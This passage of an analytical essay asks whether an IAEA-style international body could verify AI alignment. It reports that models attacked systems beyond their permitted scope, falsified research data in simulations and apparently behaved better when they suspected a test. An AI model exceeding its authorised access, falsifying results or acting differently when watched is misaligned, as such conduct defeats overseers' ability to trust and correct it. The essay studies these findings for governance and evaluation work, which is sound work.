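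These numbers are invented, and almost any attack can look rational if *H* is large enough. But Blair and Cheney both claimed certainty, which a leader who is really acting on a small chance of disaster doesn't need to do. One likely reason is that the voters and foreign governments they were addressing wanted a probability higher than 19% before supporting a war. A verdict may still affect those people even if it doesn't change a leader's mind.

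### The price of going ahead

The political scientist Alexander Thompson (2006) asks in *Coercion Through IOs* why powerful states so often take their threats and wars to international organisations when they could act alone. He argues that a body whose members have varied interests can give foreign leaders and their publics credible information. A state that submits to such a body indicates that its aims are limited, and the body's approval indicates that the consequences should be tolerable. These leaders and publics then decide how much support to give.

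Erik Voeten, another political scientist, put more weight on bargaining in a 2005 article. He argued that the Security Council's approval matters because it shows that the major powers have agreed to tolerate a use of force, and that few people see the Council as an impartial court. His account fits Iraq somewhat better, because undecided members hardly mentioned the nuclear finding in March 2003 and the sponsors failed to win agreement on the remedy.

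Terrence Chapman's work explains why a sceptical council's approval can be more informative than its refusal. Suppose the council approves 40% of justified wars and 2% of unjustified ones. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a war is justified should become about 95% confident if the council approves it. If the council refuses, their confidence should fall only to about 38%, because the council also refuses most justified wars. The same applies to votes on inspectors' findings. Russia has voted against every Board resolution censuring Iran since 2020, so another Russian "no" would be only weak evidence against the findings. Its 2006 vote to refer Iran to the Security Council was much more informative.

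Public opinion responds to these signals, at least in the United States. Chapman and Dan Reiter found in 2004 that presidents' approval ratings rose by up to nine points more in a military dispute when the Security Council backed them. In survey experiments that Joseph Grieco and colleagues published in 2011, Americans were more willing to support an intervention if they read that an international body had endorsed it. Both studies concern endorsements of force. An inspectors' finding is a weaker signal because readers have to work out what it implies for policy, and politicians quickly offer them an interpretation.

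The political price can go into the formula as an extra cost, *P*:

p > (C + P) ÷ H

With *C* at 5 and *H* at 100, a *P* of 10 raises the threshold from 0.05 to 0.15. A government that puts the danger at 0.19 still acts, but it bears a larger penalty for doing so. A *P* of 20 would raise the threshold to 0.25 and stop that government from acting. A reassuring verdict can therefore lower *p* and raise *P* and still fail to prevent action. That happened in 2003, and the failed second resolution hurt Blair more than Bush, who needed the Council less.

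Trump risked even less politically in June 2025. The University of Maryland's *Only 30% of Americans Say U.S. Attack on Iran Made It Less* reported that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans opposed military action just before Israel's attack. But the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* found that about half of Americans supported air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. In the same survey, 79% wanted diplomacy to continue, so many people must have favoured both.

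These polls measured attitudes to the policy, so they cannot show whether Grossi's statements had persuaded anyone. They do show that public opinion can do little to restrain a government, even when many voters would prefer to keep negotiating. The University of Maryland's pollsters thought that Trump had limited the backlash by ending the fighting quickly and without American casualties. The speed and the lack of casualties did not depend on whether the inspectors had been right.

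## Could an international body verify that AI is aligned?

When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, it could hand over the uranium for inspectors to weigh. A developer that wanted to prove its AI system was aligned would have no such material. Inspectors could examine the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets by training it, and run the model to see how it behaved. They would then have to work out from this evidence whether it would behave as intended when nobody was watching.

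Some of the IAEA's methods carry over to AI better than others.

| What nuclear inspectors can do | What the same step would give them for AI |
|---|---|
| Weigh the material | The number of chips and how long they ran, which indicate how powerful a model might be; there is no unit of alignment |
| Take a sample | Every number in the file, but no accepted way to read alignment from the numbers |
| Seal a container | A digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file |
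| Send a sample to a second laboratory | An identical copy, on which the second laboratory can repeat the test, along with any flaw in it |

A model may behave differently during a test, whereas uranium enriched to 60% stays at 60% whether or not anyone is measuring it. Inspectors could therefore be most certain about the chips, less certain about whether a developer had run the agreed tests, even less certain about what good results meant, and least certain about how the model behaved outside the tests.

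### Counting chips

Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips running for months, so chips are the part of AI most like uranium. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips, install cameras and keep a register of owners. They considered this already technically feasible. They preferred tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced chips. But millions of chips were already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of their locations, so a state could hide some before the first count.

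Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IAEA's framework, in which a state's declaration must be correct and complete. Countries or companies would declare their large clusters of chips and what they had used them for. To check that a declaration was correct, inspectors would confirm that the declared work had taken place and that the resulting models met the agreed rules. To check that it was complete, they would look for undeclared work on declared clusters and for undeclared clusters.

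Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips, which can supply 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. The company says it used 12 million to train a model and 8 million to serve customers, which leaves 1.6 million unexplained. A secret training run on 2,000 chips for 60 days would need 2.88 million, so it would not fit in the gap unless the figures were wrong by about 6% of the total. This works like the uranium balance at an enrichment plant. Inspectors could test the 12 million figure by repeating randomly chosen parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted.

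Most of this verifies what a developer ran and where, so a company could account for every chip-hour and still have trained an untrustworthy model. Only the check on agreed rules could bear on alignment, and Baker and colleagues leave it to others to write those rules and devise the tests.

Even the checks on conduct are not yet ready. Baker and colleagues list six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology, but interviews produced some of the weaker evidence in Iraq.

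*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones most needed to verify a treaty were the least developed. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. A meter built into each chip might take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread. Ansari writes that the EU, the United States and Britain currently have no independent technical check on the computing figures that developers report.

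Declaring clusters also carries the risk that an enemy could use the locations as targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Each of those governments could deter an attack by the other. A weaker country might see the attacks on Iran's declared plants as a better guide to its own risk.

### Running the agreed tests

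Once inspectors had found the clusters, governments might want proof that a developer had tested its model before release. The inspectors would first have to be sure that they had the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the weights and code during the test and comparing it with that of the released version. Developers often change a model after outsiders have tested it. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days with a "near-final" version of GPT-6 Astra, according to the safety report that OpenAI released with the model in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*).

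The developer would not want inspectors to copy its weights, and the inspectors would want to hide their questions so that the developer could not train the model to pass. The IAEA had the same problem when Iran obtained its questions. Some chips can protect both the weights and the questions by running only code that both parties have approved. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried this with Anthropic, another American developer. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined state.

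Scher and Thiergart call these problems mostly narrow, and engineers may well solve them. But they call making the tests effective "a complex and long-term scientific endeavor", and they advise against relying on current tests to establish how a model is inclined to behave. An inspectorate could truthfully certify that a developer had run the agreed tests on the right model, but the certificate would be only as reliable a guide to alignment as the tests themselves.

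### When a model recognises the test

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for one kind of misalignment, sabotage, in four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received tasks it could do badly on purpose, such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. A second AI system invented the users' messages and the results of the model's commands. The researchers found no sabotage by any model. An automated grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but when the researchers read a sample of these, all were false alarms.

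They did not treat this as proof of alignment. They wrote that they might have missed a model inclined to sabotage, because it might act only when highly confident of escaping detection. Model outputs also sometimes raised the possibility of a test. When the models could reason before answering, this happened in 17.1% of cases for a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

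A model's test results can mislead even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, just as a clean driving record can mislead if the driver slows down only for speed cameras. Developers reward good behaviour during training, often in situations that resemble tests, and the model may learn to behave well mainly in such situations.

Some newer models more often voice the suspicion that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier Anthropic models. Apollo found this suspicion in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. When Astra reasoned for longest, the figure was 50.6%. Given this much suspicion and the little time it had, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. These percentages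 count only what a model writes down as it reasons. Anthropic's safety report on another model, Mythos 5, described awareness of tests as "significant, and not always verbalized".

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic looked for an effect by damping the internal signals that Claude Opus 4.6 produced when it appeared to recognise a test. The model then became modestly more willing to help with misuse, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Anthropic offered two explanations, which the experiment could not distinguish. The model might behave worse in ordinary use than in tests, or considering whether a request is a test might be part of how it spots malicious requests, in which case it would do the same in ordinary use.

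OpenAI's most striking result shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Its researchers gave models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the set-up was probably easy to recognise and that, in at least half of the attempts, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

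The objection is fair but incomplete. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning mostly concerned whether the exercise was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered how the decoy was built, so suspicion alone does not explain why Astra behaved better. Astra is probably less prone to cheating in exercises of this kind, but OpenAI warned that a result of zero here did not show that the model would respect every limit on its authority elsewhere.

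A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also cast doubt on bad results. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and still did so in two of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. But Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much less alarming. UK AISI replied that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding the limits set for them. UK AISI was still investigating when OpenAI published the report.

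### A search of unknown sensitivity

As in Iraq, the reassurance from a search that finds nothing depends on *d*, the chance of detection. Inspectors in Iraq at least knew that their river sampling worked, because it had detected radioisotopes from hospitals. Souly and colleagues had no similar check, and found their automated grader hard to adjust without confirmed cases of sabotage. Testers could train a model to misbehave and see whether they caught it, but a model that went wrong by accident might be harder to catch.

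Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. Suppose also that the tests would catch 90% of misaligned models that did not recognise they were being tested, and none that did. If the tests find nothing, the official's new estimate depends on what share of misaligned models would recognise the tests.

| Share of misaligned models that would recognise the tests | Chance of detection (*d*) | Belief after finding nothing |
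|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 4% |
| Half | 0.45 | 19% |
| Nine in ten | 0.09 | 28% |
| All | 0 | 30% |

The official cannot tell which row of the table applies. That depends on the share of misaligned models that would see through the tests, whereas Apollo's 50.6% is the share of one model's samples in which it voiced suspicion. So the official can place the answer between 4% and 30%, but has no good reason to choose any particular figure in that range.

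Additional tests provide less assurance when they share a weakness. If each of 20 tests had an independent 30% chance of exposing a misaligned model, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. But if the model recognises something common to all the tests, such as a clumsily simulated user, they will all miss the misalignment. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the related problem that the AI systems Anthropic used as evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they were judging. Their agreement might reflect shared assumptions, just as ten governments' reports on Iran might have had a single source.

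Large numbers of runs can also give a false sense of precision. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, it did so in none of 20,000 runs. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate with those instructions is probably below 3 ÷ 20,000, or 0.015%. That is a very good result for those runs, but the limit doesn't apply to other tasks.

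Testers can narrow the gap by making tests more like ordinary use. Souly and colleagues copied the working environment of a real coding tool and gave models everyday programming tasks in it. When asked to tell these tests from real use, even the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could still recognise tests of whether they would sabotage safety research. Some of this may be unavoidable, because such a test must give a model a chance to do so, and the model may recognise the test because such chances are rare in real use. Souly and colleagues point out that this recognition would matter less if the model met the same tasks in real use, since it would then treat those as possible tests too.

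OpenAI had Astra take over 54,218 tasks from its staff's past work. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% for the models in the original work. An international body could repeat this kind of test only if developers let it use private records. It would also need to decide what rate of misbehaviour was acceptable, and governments have no agreed threshold for alignment comparable to the IAEA's significant quantity. At 0.063%, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags.

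In the nuclear cases, inspectors could usually learn more by getting more access, because they were trying to discover what a government already knew. An AI developer, however, may not know whether its own model is aligned. OpenAI had complete access to Astra and still wrote that finding no failures did not establish reliability. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) contrasts this situation with the software some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. That software's workings are a trade secret, so forcing the company to disclose them would largely solve the problem, but disclosing an AI model's weights and training records does not solve it if the model adjusts its behaviour when it detects a test. Rost offers this as a hypothesis based on six cases he rated himself, but OpenAI's position fits it well.

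### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues proposed an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield (2024) gives a detailed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would set safeguards, check that countries followed them, promote research and share the benefits of AI. Only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips, so the agency would have a reward to offer, which the IAEA's Board lacked with Iran after 2018.

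Belfield answers the objection that AI has no measurable material by pointing to chips. Inspectors can detect and count large clusters of chips, and fewer companies make chips than make nuclear equipment. Each type of dual-use equipment on the international nuclear export list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He accepts that his case would weaken if developers learned to train powerful models with much less computing power, or to spread the work over many small sites.

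*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and collects other objections to the analogy. Critics say that AI is a general-purpose technology developed largely by private companies, that it is digital and hard to detect, that it changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that people can learn from the nuclear case without copying it, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful.

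That is a good reason to study the IAEA but a weaker reason to build a similar agency for AI. Chips can be counted, but the count shows how powerful a model a country could train, not how the model will behave. Iran's uranium stock was likewise evidence of capability rather than of future behaviour. An agency that tracked chips could help enforce a limit on training or a requirement to run tests, and it might be well worth having even if it could not verify alignment.

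Supporters also point out that nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and the Additional Protocol came only after the IAEA's early failure in Iraq. This history is a sound reason not to reject AI inspections just because the first ones would be poor. Ansari argues from the IAEA's standard of proof that governance hardware needs to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible.

The history is less encouraging about alignment. Physicists knew how to measure enrichment before the IAEA existed, so the agency spent those decades mainly on gaining access and improving its instruments. Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure alignment, and the models change while they look for a way. Better swabs did not make uranium harder to detect, but testing one model may make the next harder to assess, because developers may train it on material that describes the tests. Chip inspections may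 also come too late, since Ansari warns that manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few firms by the time the new hardware arrives.

An international body could judge whether scientists can yet show that any advanced system is aligned, rather than certify a particular one. This would not require access to anyone's model weights.

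## How would governments and companies receive a verdict on AI alignment?

In March 2003 the IAEA's finding on Iraq hindered governments that wanted to invade. With AI, the pressure would mostly run the other way. A finding that nobody has shown advanced AI to be aligned would hinder the companies that build it and governments that want their own companies to lead. A finding that researchers had solved alignment would suit those companies and governments, and their rivals and critics would doubt it.

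Ignoring a finding about alignment would also take less effort than ignoring the IAEA's findings on Iraq did. Bush and Blair had to send an army to the Gulf and argue their case at the Security Council, and Blair had to survive a rebellion in his own party. A company would only have to carry on as before, and nobody would have to vote on that unless a law required permission. When the company releases a new model, reporters can ask why it went ahead, but it trains the model and uses it internally out of public view.

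### A verdict of "not shown"

This would be a no-assurance finding, and it would put developers in roughly the position Iran has been in since 2003. They would value their programme, know more about it than the inspectors, and control access to it. In 2003 Khatami quoted ElBaradei's "no evidence" sentence as proof of innocence. Later Iranian officials accused Amano and Grossi of bias, and Iran cut the inspectors' access after votes it disliked. A company could do much the same without lying. It could advertise that outside testers had found no sabotage, criticise their methods when they did find some, and give them fewer days with the next model.

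Iran's supporters on the Board voted against resolutions but could not protect it from sanctions or bombing. The US government might back an American developer, and the Chinese government a Chinese one, so no one abroad could easily enforce a finding against either. South Africa may therefore be a better guide than Iran to how such a developer's own government would behave. In 1993 de Klerk's government had just finished destroying its weapons records, and no major government made an issue of it.

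Foreign rivals might use the same finding to justify an attack. Hatz reviews a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack the infrastructure it depends on. A state planning such an attack could cite a verdict of "not shown" just as Israeli diplomats cited the Board's decision in June 2025. Between rival powers, an alarming finding might therefore help the side that wanted to strike, as it did in Iraq and Iran.

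### A verdict of "solved"

The closest precedent is the IAEA's reports from 2016 to 2018 on Iran's nuclear deal. Supporters of the deal quoted the reports and sometimes overstated them, but Trump withdrew anyway because most of his objections were about matters the reports didn't cover. A favourable verdict on AI alignment would leave similar objections unanswered. Evidence that a model follows its developers' intentions would not reassure a government that distrusts those developers. Beijing might well fear an American model more if it reliably did what Americans wanted.

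Critics could also use Cheney's argument that the inspectors had missed things before, and it would be stronger than it was in 2003 because nobody knows how reliably alignment tests detect misalignment. Developers would be best placed to check the verdict but would have the least reason to reopen it. So a verdict of "solved" might meet too little doubt at home if it were mistaken, and too much abroad if it were correct.

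### The UN panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came close to the verdict of "not shown" in July 2026. The General Assembly had adopted the resolution creating the panel on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. The resolution passed by consensus. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it, but let the AI resolution through, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

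The United States objected when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition, and asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported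 that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The American objection came more than four months before the panel published anything, so it cannot have been a response to the panel's findings. The panel, which has two American members, also has no power to regulate anyone. Its mandate is to assess existing research on non-military AI in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

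Voting for the panel did not commit the 117 governments to accepting an unwelcome verdict either. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", which means helping countries that are behind in AI to catch up. A government that voted for the panel for that reason might be dismayed if the panel's scientists gave others a reason to slow AI down.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of actual violations is accumulating. An agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal by itself. The report adds that, without rigorous and independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

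The sentence about guarantees is sound. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall, and the IAEA promises only "credible assurances" for the same reason. But the sentence is too weak to settle much, because a company could agree with it and change nothing. The remark about goodwill is harder to dismiss, because it points out that AI companies don't undergo the kind of independent testing that drug and aircraft makers do.

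For that remark the panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the panel. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio described how an earlier, interim edition was produced. Countries nominated 32 of the experts, another 26 people served as senior advisers, and the report made no policy recommendations because its mandate excluded them. The panel and the safety report both present evidence and leave decisions to governments. But a government that treated their findings as two separate confirmations would count some of the same evidence twice.

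The panel also takes from the safety report the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is clear it may be too late. Supporters of the 2026 attack on Iran could argue similarly, although for AI the reasoning favours restraint. In both cases the argument is a reason to act on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't settle how incomplete the evidence may be.

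Early press accounts of the panel's work were largely faithful. In *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Bengio's warning that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the panel included only findings with broad scientific agreement, and that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions.

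The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This may be good advice, but it was his own, because the panel's mandate bars it from giving any. A government that already suspected the UN of wanting to regulate AI could now quote Guterres as a reason to dismiss the scientists too.

### What companies have done so far

In the same report, the panel noted that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded certain risk thresholds. Holding back a product they could sell goes against their short-term interest, so this is some evidence that developers take bad news seriously. However, the companies set those thresholds themselves, and no outsider verifies them. Rost considers such voluntary commitments to be what actually governs the most capable systems.

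A company may release a model despite an unwelcome finding from outside the company. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite Apollo Research's inconclusive results, and while the UK AI Security Institute was still investigating.

OpenAI was more open than most of the governments in the Iraq and Iran cases, because it published an outside finding that did not help it. It also overrode that finding if a developer needs assurance before releasing a model, but not if critics must first show danger, since Apollo's conclusion then left OpenAI free to proceed. No rule required the company to wait, just as nothing in the Iran deal tied Trump's 2018 decision to the IAEA's measurements.

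### How AI differs from uranium

A misaligned model would do some of its earliest damage inside the company that built it, where it writes code and handles research. This gives developers a reason to welcome the truth. Bush and Blair did not have that reason, because Iraqis bore most of the harm of the mistake in 2003.

A company would still bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would lose 5 by pausing and the world would lose 100 in a disaster. By the reasoning applied earlier to governments, a company that bore the whole loss should pause if the chance of disaster was above 5%. If it bore a tenth of the loss, the chance would have to be above 50%. If there was also an even chance that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, pausing would avert only half the expected harm, so the company would just break even by pausing if disaster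 was otherwise certain. A company could therefore keep going even if it believed a warning and stood to lose from ignoring it.

Governments can change those numbers in ways they could not with Iraq or Iran. An agreement that made rivals pause as well would bring the threshold back to 50%. A law that made developers pay for more of the damage would lower it further. Hatz describes research on nuclear liability law as a possible model. That law makes plant operators responsible for accidents and requires them to carry insurance.

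Domestic law could also reverse the burden of proof. Rost describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI, of which it had authorised more than 1,250 by early 2025. Manufacturers must demonstrate that a device is safe and effective, and the FDA can later recall it or withdraw its authorisation. Under a similar law on alignment, a company that sold an AI system despite a verdict of "not shown" would be breaking the law. The IAEA never had comparable power over Iran, let alone over the United States.

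But the FDA mostly judges narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess, and it had authorised no generative AI device. If researchers don't know how to demonstrate alignment, a law that requires proof of it amounts to a ban on advanced models. A ban may be the right policy, but governments that want to win a technological race are unlikely to adopt one through a testing rule.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, each with only one or two of the largest training runs a year. An inspectorate could follow every one of them. But the same concentration means that the US and Chinese governments could determine whether a verdict is accepted. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Most other governments, including many rich ones,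 lack the experts to assess the most advanced models, so they would have to rely on someone else's judgment, probably that of whichever side they already trusted.

Rival governments may see even a fair verdict as an attempt to gain an advantage. After the Second World War, American officials proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body should control dangerous nuclear activities. According to a study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead. An agreed pause in AI would likewise keep the leading companies ahead, and a government whose companies were behind could suspect the scientists of serving the leader. A verdict of "solved" carries the risk that competitors will deploy immature systems sooner. Another study Hatz reviews found that investment in safety can increase danger when it has this effect.

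Inspectors of AI would also have less time. The Board took 22 months after the 2003 report on Iran to find the country non-compliant. In that time, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model that was inspected. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report in about three months, but its next annual report is due for a conference in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. The panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, that length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports.

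### Would better rules have helped?

Governments could agree in advance on how they will respond to each finding. They did this with Iran, and it largely worked. Iran received the promised sanctions relief in 2016, after the IAEA verified that it had taken the agreed steps, and the deal's snapback procedure restored UN sanctions in 2025 despite opposition from Russia and China. Resolution 1441 on Iraq was much vaguer about who would decide whether Saddam had missed his final opportunity to comply, and Blair ended up deciding for Britain. The main gap in the Iran deal was that it set no penalty for a party that withdrew while the IAEA was still finding that Iran complied.

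However, the North Korean and Libyan cases suggest that governments agree on findings most easily when the findings have no consequences. If a verdict of "not shown" automatically stopped a release worth billions of dollars, companies and their governments would put far more pressure on the people who had to write it.

The penalty would also have to affect the countries that lead in AI. Belfield's proposed ban on exporting advanced chips to uncertified states would do little to the United States, where Nvidia designs most of them. He therefore also suggests that governments require domestic companies to accept oversight before accumulating large numbers of chips. This could work, but each government would have to enforce the rule against its own leading companies.

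Publishing the evidence would have helped more with Iran than with Iraq. ElBaradei gave his reasons on Iraq in public in 2003. But the May 2025 report on Iran stayed confidential until the eve of one war, and the February 2026 report until the first week of the next, so few people could check politicians' accounts of the findings while it still mattered.

Alignment testers cannot publish everything, because their questions may end up in the next model's training data. The UN panel notes that testers increasingly keep such material private for this reason. They could still publish their methods and results at once, and the questions when they retire a test. But publication would not help with models that recognise when they are being tested.

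Fixed wording would take little effort, and the Iranian record suggests how to draft it. Khatami and Bolton both quoted ElBaradei's "no evidence" sentence of 2003 without the warning beside it, and in June 2025 Grossi left the reassurance out of his own speech. A rule requiring both the reassurance and the warning would have prevented Grossi's omission. The two should also be in the same sentence, to make it harder for others to quote one without the other. The wording for AI might look like this.

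| Finding | Required wording |
|---|---|
| No evidence, known sensitivity | "In tests that would catch about [share] of misaligned models, [version] showed no sign of misalignment." |
| No evidence, unknown sensitivity | "In tests of unknown sensitivity, [version] showed no sign of misalignment." |
| No assurance | "Without [named evidence], we cannot say whether [version] is aligned or misaligned." |

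A minister or marketing department could still quote only half of one of these sentences, but readers would notice the missing words more easily if every report used the same wording. The last version would also improve on "no scientific guarantees" because it requires its writers to name the evidence that would change their minds.

Protecting inspectors' jobs and funding would have changed little in the case of Iraq, since ElBaradei reported what he found in 2003 anyway and still won another term in 2005. The case for protection is stronger with Grossi, who is seeking a UN post that any permanent member of the Security Council can deny him. People may suspect, fairly or not, that this ambition shapes what he says. Limiting the IAEA's director general to a single long term, and barring them from other UN jobs for some years afterward, would remove that suspicion.

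The UN's AI panel is more vulnerable to political pressure than the IAEA. All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029, so a hostile government could contest the whole membership at once, and the United States has already forced a vote on the full list. Staggered terms would make that harder. The panel says in its report that it could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and a body that depends on so few donors is easy to defund. In February, Britain's delegate suggested that the panel publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. Such rules would let outsiders check whether a member with suspect loyalties had changed a conclusion, though they would not have protected Amano from criticism over his reported assurances to the Americans.

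Loss of access did the most damage in the nuclear cases, in Iraq after 1998 and in Iran. Domestic law would help inspectors keep access to AI companies, since a company cannot expel an inspector who has a court order as easily as Iran could bar one from the IAEA. The law would help much less if the company's own government wanted the inspector gone.

Unlike uranium, an AI model can be copied, so a neutral laboratory could keep a copy of every model it tested and go on testing it after the developer stopped cooperating with inspectors. Developers would reasonably object that someone might steal the copy. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company's own security could be relied on to stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff, so the laboratory would need better security than the companies have. The copy would also become outdated. A year after cooperation ended, inspectors would know a great deal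 about a model that the developer no longer used, much as the IAEA can still estimate how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran had on 13 June 2025.
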